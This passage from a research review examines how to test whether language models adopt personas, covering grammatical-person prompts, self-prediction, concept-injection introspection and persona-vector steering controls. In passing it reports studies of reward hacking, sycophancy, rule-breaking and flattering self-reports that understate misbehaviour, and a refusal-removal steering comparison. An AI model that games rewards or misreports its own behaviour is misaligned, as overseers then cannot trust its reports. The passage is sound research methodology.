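*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for the third person in difficult decisions, such as which patient should get a kidney. Each of its 345 dilemmas came with descriptions of a "Character A" who held particular values, and the models had to judge whether an action was acceptable from that character's perspective. Accuracy was significantly lower when the question was in the first person. The descriptions also usually moved the models further towards the character's values in the third person, although the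 first person worked better for steering towards safety over self-esteem. Lee and colleagues suggest that training had already emphasised safety. If so, asking in the first person may bring in more of the model's usual preferences, which compete with the character's, and addressing the model as "you" would be a less effective way to get the character's answers than asking about the character.

Older results are less consistent. Kovač and colleagues found neither "you are" nor the third-person wording better overall, although GPT-4 scored highest with the third person on all three questionnaires. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, an interview format reduced stereotyping and brought answers closer to those of real respondents. That format states the persona's identity in the interviewee's own replies, which the model then continues, so it resembles putting the trader's words in an assistant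 message. Even the study's "think of" format requires the model to answer as the person described. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote the same scenes about tactful feedback in the first, second and third person, but their main results average over the three.

### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that gives a model the same persona description once as its own and once as a quotation, and asks for the model's own choice both times. This would be the most direct test of adoption. The experiments on grammatical person change the task along with the pronoun, and the self-index study holds the text fixed but uses texts with no character in them.

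Combining the two would be fairly easy. The trader's three sentences could appear in an earlier assistant message or in a user's message, followed by the offer of the coin flip. Comparing the user's version with Smith's would show how much of any shift in the user's version came from the model trying to suit the user. The adoption contrast would compare the assistant version with Smith's. In an open-weight model, researchers could then remove the self-index from the assistant version. If the rate of coin flips fell towards the rate in Smith's version, and editing random directions barely changed it, the extra coin flips would depend on the model treating the trader's words as its own.

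## Questions about "you" compared with questions about another model

In many persona studies, researchers ask the model to describe itself. A model with the reckless trader prompt might answer that it would take the coin flip 80 times out of 100, and a researcher might treat this as evidence that it has adopted the trader's standpoint. But the answer could be a guess about what any AI system would do with that prompt. In a generic-subject control, the researcher tests this by keeping the situation the same and asking about AI systems in general. In a third-person control, the question is about one particular other model. If the answers to these questions are as accurate as the model's self-description, the first-person standpoint hasn't made the self-description more informative.

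### Predicting measured behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they actually did. It used nine behavioural evaluations, on topics such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. It tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model ran both with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total. The study is the most thorough test so far of whether asking about "you" adds anything, though it isn't about personas.

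Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measured how often the model showed a certain behaviour in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model then predicted in how many of 100 such situations it would do this. The score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. A model that gives the same number every time scores 0.

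| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact evaluation questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the models' predictions, but being asked about themselves rather than another model didn't. The paired difference in the second row is −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any first-person advantage is probably very small. Models also had no special advantage in using information about their own past behaviour. When they saw their own measured rates on other conditions, their predictions reached +0.19, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same records.

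Blandfort and Pawar also averaged the other models' predictions about themselves. This average predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own answers did (+0.35 compared with +0.24). The comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging several answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer test scores each model's answers separately against its own behaviour and against the behaviour of other models. The average correlation was +0.27 for a model's own behaviour and +0.25 for that of others, so each model's answers described other models almost as accurately as itself.

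These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because then there would be nothing model-specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation belongs to the individual model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. Estimates of the share ranged from about 0.04 for exam accuracy to about 0.97 for breaking airline rules. The exam estimate is low because the same subjects are hard for different models.

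On the airline tasks, where there was most to know, the first-person question looked better. When models saw the start of each task, the correlation between their predicted and actual rule-breaking was +0.11 with the first-person question and −0.09 with the generic one. For handing the customer over to a human, the correlations were +0.22 and +0.02. However, each correlation covers only seven conditions, and the other models' averaged answers about themselves did about as well (+0.24 and +0.21). If the advantage came from models knowing something about themselves, it would depend on which model was answering, and it doesn't seem to.

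### First-person answers are more flattering

The first-person question did change how high the estimates were. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models that saw only a description estimated their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. For exam accuracy, the models rated themselves higher than AI agents in general, by 7 points with a description and 2 with the exact questions. A general tendency to give low numbers for oneself can't explain both results.

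A more flattering answer can be the more accurate one. One evaluation measured reward hacking, defined as choosing an answer that the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. Given only a description, the models' estimates were 2 points below the measured rate for themselves and 31 points above it for AI agents in general. On misuse under pressure, both estimates were too low, by 42 and 35 points respectively. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it should carry less weight than the comparisons they planned.

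The bias matters for persona studies because a persona could weaken it without changing behaviour. Suppose a model takes the coin flip 40% of the time but reports 10%, because it has learned to present itself as careful. The trader prompt might lead it to report 40%. Its self-report would then rise by 30 percentage points even if its choices stayed the same.

### Testing whether the two wordings are a minimal pair

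The original questions were not a minimal pair, in which only one thing differs. The generic version had an extra introduction, and it asked how many of 100 agents would act a certain way instead of how many times one agent would. Both versions also described the situation as happening to "you", so a model could have answered both by predicting its own behaviour and, in the generic version, reported the result as a fact about AI agents.

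In an appendix, Blandfort and Pawar separated these factors with four wordings. The description referred to either "you" or an AI assistant, and the final question was about either "you" or a typical capable AI assistant.

| Description | Final question | r, description only | r, exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" | "You" | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| "You" | Typical assistant | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| Third person | "You" | +0.07 | +0.37 |
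| Third person | Typical assistant | +0.06 | +0.38 |

Only the last two rows are a minimal pair, differing just in the subject of the final question. Changing the subject made a difference of +0.01 with a description (interval −0.06 to +0.08) and −0.01 with the exact questions (−0.08 to +0.06). The match in the description-only column is weak evidence because both wordings had almost no predictive value. The match with the exact questions is better evidence because both wordings had some predictive value, although the evaluation questions kept their original wording. This check used the six smaller models and the data on which the researchers had tuned their methods, so its figures differ from the headline results and don't cover the frontier models.

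The wordings were equally accurate but produced different answers. With the third-person description and no exact questions, 75% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 54% of those about a typical assistant. According to Blandfort and Pawar, "would you" tends to get a policy statement, such as "I would not", while the generic question gets a frequency estimate.

If the difference between the two answers contains some self-knowledge, a model that rates itself higher than a typical assistant should tend to have a higher measured rate than other models. Blandfort and Pawar correlated these two gaps and found correlations between −0.03 and +0.05, none clearly different from zero. This is probably the most useful check in the study, because it tests whether the effect of the word "you" carries any information about the model itself.

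A model's answers to third-person questions may still depend on its own abilities. When models saw exam questions and predicted another named model's score, their predictions fitted their own results better (+0.28) than the named model's (+0.21). The models seem to have worked through the questions themselves. If a model gives matching answers about itself and another model, both answers could therefore draw on self-knowledge. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because answers based largely on self-knowledge should have fitted other models much worse than the actual answers did.

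### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Predicting one's own behaviour requires knowledge of a long-run tendency. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested reports about a temporary state that the experimenter controls. The method is concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added that vector, v, to the activations at one layer, h, with a chosen strength α:

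h′ = h + αv

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the production Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. He acknowledges that he didn't directly show that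 the model represents its state as a state, which is one of his criteria for introspective awareness.

The unrelated questions rule out a general bias towards "yes", but not a bias that appears only when the prompt talks about injected thoughts. They also don't test whether the model treats the thought as its own. Lindsey says it is an open question how far models bind internal states to the Assistant character rather than to the user or anyone else in the conversation.

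### Asking about a thought in another model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Among coherent responses, detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, both with injections at layer 30. Without an injection, neither model falsely claimed to detect one, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

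Lederman and Mahowald's third-person control kept the injection in the model under test, but showed it a transcript of a researcher asking another model about injected thoughts and asked whether the researcher had injected one into that other model. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the third-person detection rate was as high as the first-person rate, and at some injection strengths it was higher. They take this as a sign that the reports at those layers come from a bias towards answering "yes" to this kind of prompt.

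A clear first-person advantage remained in Qwen at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6. Even there, injection led to some absurd answers. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time, and said in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought of its own more often than it gave either of these answers, so a bias towards "yes" in such setups seems to explain only part of the effect.

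In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the surviving advantage as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model reads its own state rather than inferring it. They later lost confidence in this because the third-person prompt was also much longer. When they used the long transcript format but told Qwen it was the model in the transcript, its detection rate in the early layers was low too. They also wrote a short third-person prompt, in which Qwen judged whether the researcher had injected a thought into another speaker called Chat.

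| Who received the thought, according to the prompt | Short prompt | Long transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | High | Low |
| Another model | Often significantly lower, but well above the long version | Low |

The answer therefore depends on which prompts are compared. In the long format, changing which model the question was about made little difference, but both rates were low, which left little room for a difference to appear. In the short format, the first-person rate was often still higher. That supports direct access, but the short third-person prompt gave Chat a role that doesn't exist in the model's normal chat format, which could have lowered the third-person rate. Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude that these models can introspect, but are less sure than before that the models do so by direct access.

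The researchers argue that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, the wrong concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model named the right concept much less often.

If that is right, some of the third-person "yes" answers may reflect more than bias. A model that notices something unusual without knowing its source might attribute it to the model in the transcript. The matching rates would then mean that the model can't tell whose state it has detected, rather than that it has detected nothing. Either way, they would be evidence against a report from a self-indexed standpoint.

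### Claims of subjective experience

A first-person report may also change because the prompt encourages a certain way of talking. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested whether focusing a model on its own processing makes it claim to have experiences. They gave each of seven models a first task and, after it responded, asked about the current state of the interaction, "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" They ran 50 trials per model in each condition, and another model judged whether each answer reported an experience.

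| First task | Words in the prompt | Claims, six other models | Claims, Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on focus itself, stay with the present state and feed output back into input | 47 | 66% to 100% | 100% |
| Write a history of the Roman empire, building on earlier output | 34 | 0% | 82% |
| Generate ideas about consciousness as a concept | 22 | 0% to 2% | 22% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 100% |

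The effect in the six other models is very large, and Berg and colleagues report that it also appeared with paraphrases of the first prompt. But the controls don't match that prompt closely. The history task is similarly repetitive but on a different topic, and the consciousness task is on a related topic but doesn't ask the model to attend to anything. The prompts also differ in length, though that seems unlikely to produce such a large effect by itself.

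A more serious problem is that only the self-referential prompt forbids "abstract, third-person explanations". The usual denial, that an AI language model has no subjective experience, is a general explanation of what AI models are. The self-referential prompt therefore discourages the answer that would count as a "no", and the control prompts do not.

It is also unclear whose experience the final question refers to. After several lines about pure focus and the present moment, a model might describe the experience of whoever seems to be speaking in that text. The self-referential prompt could sound like a meditation exercise even though Berg and colleagues deliberately avoided the words "you" and "consciousness" in it.

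For Claude 4 Opus, the size of the effect depended heavily on the control. The self-referential prompt raised its rate of claims by 78 percentage points compared with the consciousness task and by 18 compared with the history task, but did not raise it compared with having no first task. Berg and colleagues suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers a disclaimer the model learned in training. If so, the rate of claims partly measures how well each prompt avoids that disclaimer.

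They also tested whether the claims were role play, using features inside Llama 3.3 70B that seemed to relate to deception and role play. Suppressing these features made the model more likely to say it was conscious, and amplifying them made it less likely. This is evidence against the simplest role-play explanation, which predicts the opposite. But training also teaches models to deny being conscious, and the features might contribute to those denials whether or not the denials are true.

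A better-matched control would keep the instructions about present focus and the ban on abstract explanations, but direct attention to something else, such as a candle flame. Another would have the model write about a character who is focusing on focus, and then ask about the model's own experience. A third would keep the original prompt but ask what another AI system would experience after receiving it. If the model attributed the same experience to that system, its claim about itself could reflect a general expectation about what such prompts do.

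### What a third-person match can refute

If a model answers the same way about itself and about another model, the match can refute the claim that a particular report depends on the model's own standpoint. If its answers about itself predict its behaviour no better than its answers to a generic question, researchers can't treat the first-person answers as privileged evidence about that model. The comparison requires prompts of the same length and format, and a measure that can show a difference. A match doesn't prove that the model has no information about itself, because it may also use that information when answering about others.

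A difference that remains after the control isn't necessarily evidence of a standpoint either. Developers train models to talk about themselves in certain ways, such as declining to claim consciousness or saying that they wouldn't do anything harmful. The word "you" can trigger these habits even if the model has no special knowledge of its own state. The flattering bias looks like one of these habits, since it changed the models' estimates without making them better at predicting behaviour. In the injection experiments, the base models that Lindsey tested made false claims fairly often, and none scored above zero once he subtracted these, which suggests that later training is also important for drawing out reports of the injections.

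Some open-weight models internally mark their own messages. This mark might let a model draw on information when answering questions about "you" that it can't use when answering questions about another model, but nobody has shown that the mark carries information about how the model will behave.

With the reckless trader, an experimenter could ask the model for estimates about itself and about a typical AI assistant, with and without the persona. Suppose the trader prompt raises the model's estimate of its own coin flips from 10 to 80 out of 100, but raises its estimate for a typical assistant only from 25 to 30. The model would then have applied the description to itself and not to AI systems in general. But another model that read the same prompt could also predict 80.

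The model's answers would therefore need to be more accurate than that outside prediction. The experimenter could try many persona prompts, measure how often the model takes the coin flip under each, and compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a separate model that has read the same prompts. If the separate model is just as accurate, the self-reports show only that the model can predict its behaviour from its prompt.

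## Activation steering: is the direction a persona, a topic or a disturbance?

In activation steering, the experimenter leaves the prompt alone and adds a steering vector to the model's activations while it writes the answer. This can make a model take more coin flips without the word "reckless" appearing anywhere in its context, which rules out the wording of the prompt as a direct cause. But researchers usually make the vector from a model's responses to persona prompts, so it can carry the vocabulary, tone and subject matter of those responses along with any point of view.

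### Building a persona vector and adding it

The standard method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits. For recklessness, it would go like this:

1. Write some instructions that ask for reckless behaviour and some that ask for caution, and put the same questions to the model under both.
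2. Have a judge model score the responses, and keep those that clearly show the intended trait or its absence.
3. For each response x, record the activations at one layer and average them over all its tokens. Call the result h(x).
4. Average h(x) over the reckless responses (D⁺) and over the cautious ones (D⁻), then subtract:

v = mean of h(x) over D⁺ − mean of h(x) over D⁻

To steer, the experimenter adds v to the activations at that layer with a strength α (h′ = h + αv), as Lindsey did with the vector for "bread". A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for reckless responses and (1, 1) for cautious ones. Then v is (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 turns an activation of (1, 4) into (2, 4).

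The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups, including unwanted ones. If the reckless responses are also shorter and more excitable, v will contain some brevity and excitement. The subtraction also removes whatever the groups share. If the model speaks as a reckless trader in one group and a cautious trader in the other, it speaks as an assigned character in both. That shared standpoint should largely cancel out, leaving the trait in v.

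Chen and colleagues describe their vectors as directions for character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A persona includes traits, but also a history and views. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for showing the target behaviour and prompting scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge about a person. Average coherence was also lower with steering, at 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting, so better-tuned steering might narrow the gap.

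### What the Assistant Axis measures

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, contrasted the default Assistant with a large cast of characters instead of contrasting two levels of one trait. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. Averaging the activations over a role's responses gives a role vector. The axis is the difference between the default Assistant and the average role:

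axis = mean activation as the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

Averaging over so many characters should cancel most of their individual traits and leave what separates the Assistant from characters in general. In a separate analysis that supports this, the role vectors varied most along a direction similar to the axis (at the middle layer, the cosine was at least 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards at the other.

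Lu and colleagues claim that the axis captures how far a model is operating in its default Assistant mode. As evidence, they steered models that had been prompted to play ordinary roles, such as a lawyer. Without steering, the models tended to take on these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Steering them slightly away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt the role fully. According to Anthropic's summary, some models invented names for themselves and claimed years of professional experience. With stronger steering, they sometimes wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt was.

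The invented careers are good evidence that the axis affects who the model claims to be, because a change of style alone wouldn't make the model give a secretary a name. The mystical prose suggests that the axis also contains a style, from dry and professional to dramatic. It probably contains a habit of speech too, because it uses only the responses in which the model fully played the role, and by definition these never mention being an AI. Steering away from the Assistant might therefore work partly by suppressing the sentence "I am a language model", which leaves nothing to contradict the role in the prompt.

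### Random, shuffled and content-matched directions

Any sufficiently large push changes what a model writes. The steering equivalent of unrelated prose is a null direction, a vector of the same length added at the same layer but without the trait. Some null directions share more with the persona vector than others:

| Null direction | What it shares with the persona vector | What it helps rule out |
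|---|---|---|
| Random | Length and layer | General disturbance |
| Built from shuffled labels | Also the responses used to build it | Any direction along which those responses happen to vary |
| Built from another topic or style | Length, layer and a coherent difference between two kinds of text | The effect of any meaningful push |

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used the random and shuffled controls. They took copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its pre-training and built vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To make strengths comparable between copies, they rescaled each vector:

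h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c is the size of the push as a fraction of μ. For three of the traits c was 0.5, so the push was half as long as a typical activation, which is large enough to make disturbance a serious possibility.

For the random control, they drew a direction at random and applied it with the same c. For the shuffled control, they took the responses behind the real vector, swapped each response's label between trait and opposite with probability 1/2, and repeated the subtraction. They ran each control with three random seeds for all four traits at five checkpoints.

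The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls wherever the two could be compared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the controls "clean nulls across every trait", which is fair for evil, where neither control raised the score, but less accurate for sycophancy. There, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases (two controls at five checkpoints), while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points out of 100.

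The different results for evil and sycophancy could be a floor effect. Unsteered models scored only about 1.5 for evil, so a disturbance could hardly lower the score. If ordinary responses contain more sycophancy than evil, garbling them will remove some of it, and the change from the unsteered score will understate the specific effect of the sycophancy vector. For example, if a random push of the same size lowers sycophancy by 5 points and the real vector raises it by 40, the specific effect is 45 points.

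The opposite problem occurs when a model already shows a trait. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b scored at least 70 without steering on all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented, and that steering raised these scores by at most 10 points. A small gain on an already high score is weak evidence about whether the vector contains the trait.

A random swap rarely balances the two groups exactly, so the shuffled control vector can still point partly toward or away from the trait. Rescaling the vector to full length magnifies this leftover component, and three seeds may not be enough to average it out.

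### Random directions with visible effects

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, show how easily a random direction can look meaningful. They studied Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They steered each selected feature both positively and negatively on 12 prompts, with three samples each time, and grouped the responses by prompt type and sign of steering into six groups of 12. A feature passed if a judge model identified the same effect in at least 10 of the 12 responses in at least two groups.

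They then put 50 random directions per layer through the same test:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of these with no distinct effect | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Share of real features with no distinct effect | 26% | 26% | 21% |

"No distinct effect" means the effect varied too much between groups, or was too weak, to put the direction in any class. Many random directions therefore produced a repeatable change, and a few produced a recognisable mood, such as "melancholic". An experimenter who tested only one direction and found a consistent effect would have had little reason to call that direction a persona.

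None of the 86 random directions that passed made the model behave more like the Assistant, for example by adding that it is an AI. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a large enough push doesn't produce these effects by itself. But few of the real features had such effects either (8 of 108 at the early layer, 5 of 225 at the middle layer and 2 of 196 at the late one). If random directions had these effects at the same rates, the chance of seeing none would be about 6% at the early layer, 51% at the middle layer, 81% at the late one and 3% across all three. The evidence is therefore reasonable for the early layer and weak for the others.

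The comparison also isn't fully matched, because the real features had already passed filters for being active in the right contexts, while the random directions came from anywhere in the activation space. In another experiment, the researchers used a closer control to test whether certain features push the model from the Assistant towards a persona, measured along an axis like Lu and colleagues'. A feature can do this simply because it already points along the axis. So they steered with 40 randomly chosen features, estimated how much movement to expect from a feature's angle with the axis, and subtracted that amount from the measured movement.

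They tested only eleven features of this kind, but each one, at its best layer, moved the model 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random features beyond this expectation. The lower end of that range is unremarkable, since about one random feature in six would exceed 1.0. The very small p-values (below 10⁻⁶ at most layers) show that the movement was consistent across prompts, but they don't measure how unusual the feature was.

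A vector that produces more coin flips than a random direction must therefore have some specific content, but that content could be the topic of gambling or an excitable style. A random direction contains neither, so this comparison is no more evidence that the model adopted the persona than the comparison with the ocean-currents paragraph. To rule out an excitable style, the experimenter could build a vector from excitable and calm weather reports and check whether it produces as many coin flips.

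### Steered choices in economic games

Most steering studies have a judge model rate the text for a trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, also measured choices, as the coin-flip example does. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its altruistic and selfish answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3.

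Disturbance could produce much of that rise, because a model that named a random amount between $0 and $100 would give $50 on average. Subtracting the same vector is an easy control, because it reverses the direction of the push without changing its size. Mild negative steering made the model slightly more selfish, as expected. But at strengths beyond −2, it offered more money in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model, but disturbance would explain the result equally well.

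The model's reasoning makes pure disturbance a less likely explanation. At a strength of 3, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response, up from 0.02 without steering, and "utility" almost vanished from the responses in the Dictator Game. Random damage is very unlikely to change the wording in this way. Steering with a random vector of the same length would still help to show how much of the extra $40 is due to altruism.

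Steering sometimes affected the model's words and choices differently. In a game about trusting someone who had betrayed it, a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving to the judge, but its choices became less forgiving because it talked about rebuilding confidence and sent small, cautious sums. A recklessness vector could likewise make the model talk about big swings while it still chose the certain £50. A study that rated only the text would count this as adoption of the trader's character.

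### Equal size or equal effect

The null directions so far have had the same length as the persona vector, which tests whether the vector does more than an arbitrary push of the same size. An experimenter can instead match the effect, by adjusting the strength of each direction until both produce the same rate of coin flips, and then compare everything else. If a random direction reaches that rate only when the text has become gibberish, arbitrary disturbance is a poor explanation of what the persona vector does.

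*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used both kinds of matching to compare two ways of stopping a model from refusing harmful requests. One removed sparse features related to refusal at a single layer. The other steered against a refusal direction built, like a persona vector, by subtracting average activations. In Gemma-2-9B, removing features seemed more effective for the same total change to the activations.

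But they had spread the steering over all the layers, so it was weak at each one. When they steered only at the layer where they removed the features, the advantage reversed at every size of change, with steering producing up to 29 percentage points more responses that were both harmful and coherent. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-27B, removing features kept a large advantage, but only over steering at all layers, the comparison that had been misleading for the 9B model. A random direction spread over many layers would be an equally unfair control for a persona vector added at one layer.

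Luo and colleagues counted only coherent responses because their automated judge sometimes labelled garbled text unsafe. A judge could mislabel garbled text as reckless in the same way. Bas and Novak found that trait scores rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. A comparison at one fixed strength could therefore test one vector at its peak and another well past it. Comparing both trait scores and coherence across the range of strengths avoids this.

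### Many directions with the same effect

A persona vector that passes all these tests still might not be the direction that the model uses when it plays the persona. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one vector. For a small push, the change in the model's output is roughly proportional to the push:

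output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

Here J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each output score. Suppose there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. In a toy model whose output depends only on the first of two numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect, although they are 72 degrees apart and one is about three times as long.

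The proof has gaps. It covers only the linear approximation, and it requires some directions to have no effect at all. The researchers infer the existence of such directions from the general redundancy of large networks. Their definition also requires equivalent vectors to give the same outputs on every prompt, but J changes with the prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may affect the outputs on another.

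Their experiments are suggestive but not conclusive. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector changed five traits in two small models by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible difference. This result is less impressive if the steering vector is long, because the addition then barely changes its direction. A steering vector of length 10 would turn by less than 6 degrees. In a stricter test with 50 perpendicular directions per trait, the average difference exceeded the cutoff for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama 3.1 8B.

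They also built a second vector for each trait, from the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine with the first vector ranged from −0.54 (about 123 degrees apart), for sentiment in Llama, to 0.32. The two vectors still had similar effects, never more than 0.27 standard deviations apart. But two vectors that barely affected a trait would also have similar effects, so the test needs a positive control showing that each vector clearly changes the trait compared with no steering.

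A successful steering experiment shows only that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour. Length and angle are also imperfect measures for comparing steering vectors. Part of a vector's length may have no effect on behaviour, so matching vectors by length can make one look weaker than it is. Two vectors at a wide angle may still have the same effect.

### Enacted and narrated versions of one trait

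A stronger test would build one recklessness vector from responses in which the model speaks as the trader, and another from the same sentences quoted as Smith's words or from encyclopedia text about risk-taking. Each vector would be the difference between the reckless text and a cautious version of it. If the vectors are nearly parallel and produce equally many coin flips, the trait's content can explain the effect. If only the first vector changes the model's choices, speaking as the trader contributes to the effect beyond the trait's content.

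Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study comes closest of those discussed here. Early versions of OLMo hadn't learned to follow system prompts, so they continued text about a man called Alex, who was either malicious or kind. A typical question began "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". The model had no reason to treat Alex as itself, yet vectors from this text steered the finished chat model, in its normal chat format, towards the same traits. A direction can therefore make the Assistant behave worse even when it comes entirely from text about someone else.

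Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as support for the persona selection account, in which post-training draws on characters learned in pre-training. The result also fits the content explanation. The vector might contain malice as a topic or tone, in which case adding it to the tokens of the Assistant's response would make the response malicious, regardless of whose malice it was originally.

For the evil trait, they also compared three kinds of text: descriptions of Alex, dialogues in which the model wrote his lines, and stories told in the third person. The table shows how many points each vector added to the evil score in each setting:

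| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogue | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All the increases except the +3.7 were statistically significant. The vector from third-person stories made Alex's spoken lines at least as evil as the vector from his own lines did, but this ordering isn't reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different judge, evil in dialogue reached 47.8 with the dialogue vector and 33.9 with the story vector. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the strongest vector in each setting was the one built from the same kind of text.

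The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5. The choice of judge can't explain this, because vectors built from the same kind of text with different judges had cosines of at least 0.93. Some of the gap may come from differences in content. For instance, steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. The vector for a single trait therefore depends on the form of the source text, even when none of the text is about the model.

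Danilov and colleagues compared acting with narrating. Gemma either spoke as a persona, such as a dog called Poppy, or wrote stories about characters. Features linked to immersive, literary writing were active in both cases but rarely in the default Assistant. Features linked to the Assistant's own traits remained active in the personas but were almost absent in the stories. One of these, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from every persona.

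They conclude that a persona keeps an Assistant-like core and a story character doesn't. That would be a difference between speaking as someone and writing about someone. But in the persona conversations the user had feelings to validate, while in the story condition the user only asked for a story. The characters also differed. A story in which Poppy answers the same user would be a better match.

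Sun and Zhang compared a model's own altruism with the altruism it expected from others. They built a second vector from scenarios in which the model predicted how generous another player would be to it. This vector changed the model's predictions more than the vector for its own altruism did, so the two are partly distinct. The distinction could be between self and other, but it could also be between deciding and predicting, or between giving and receiving.

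The angle between an enacted and a quoted vector would be hard to interpret by itself, so it would help to steer with the part that enacting adds. If e and q are the enacted and quoted vectors, both scaled to length 1, that part is

r = e − (e · q)q

where e · q is their cosine. With a cosine of 0.47, r has a length of 0.88, so most of the enacted vector would lie outside the quoted one. Some of r would be grammar and formatting, such as the word "I" and the markers of an assistant message. The experimenter could therefore calculate r for an unrelated character, such as a patient gardener, which would contain the same formatting but nothing about risk.

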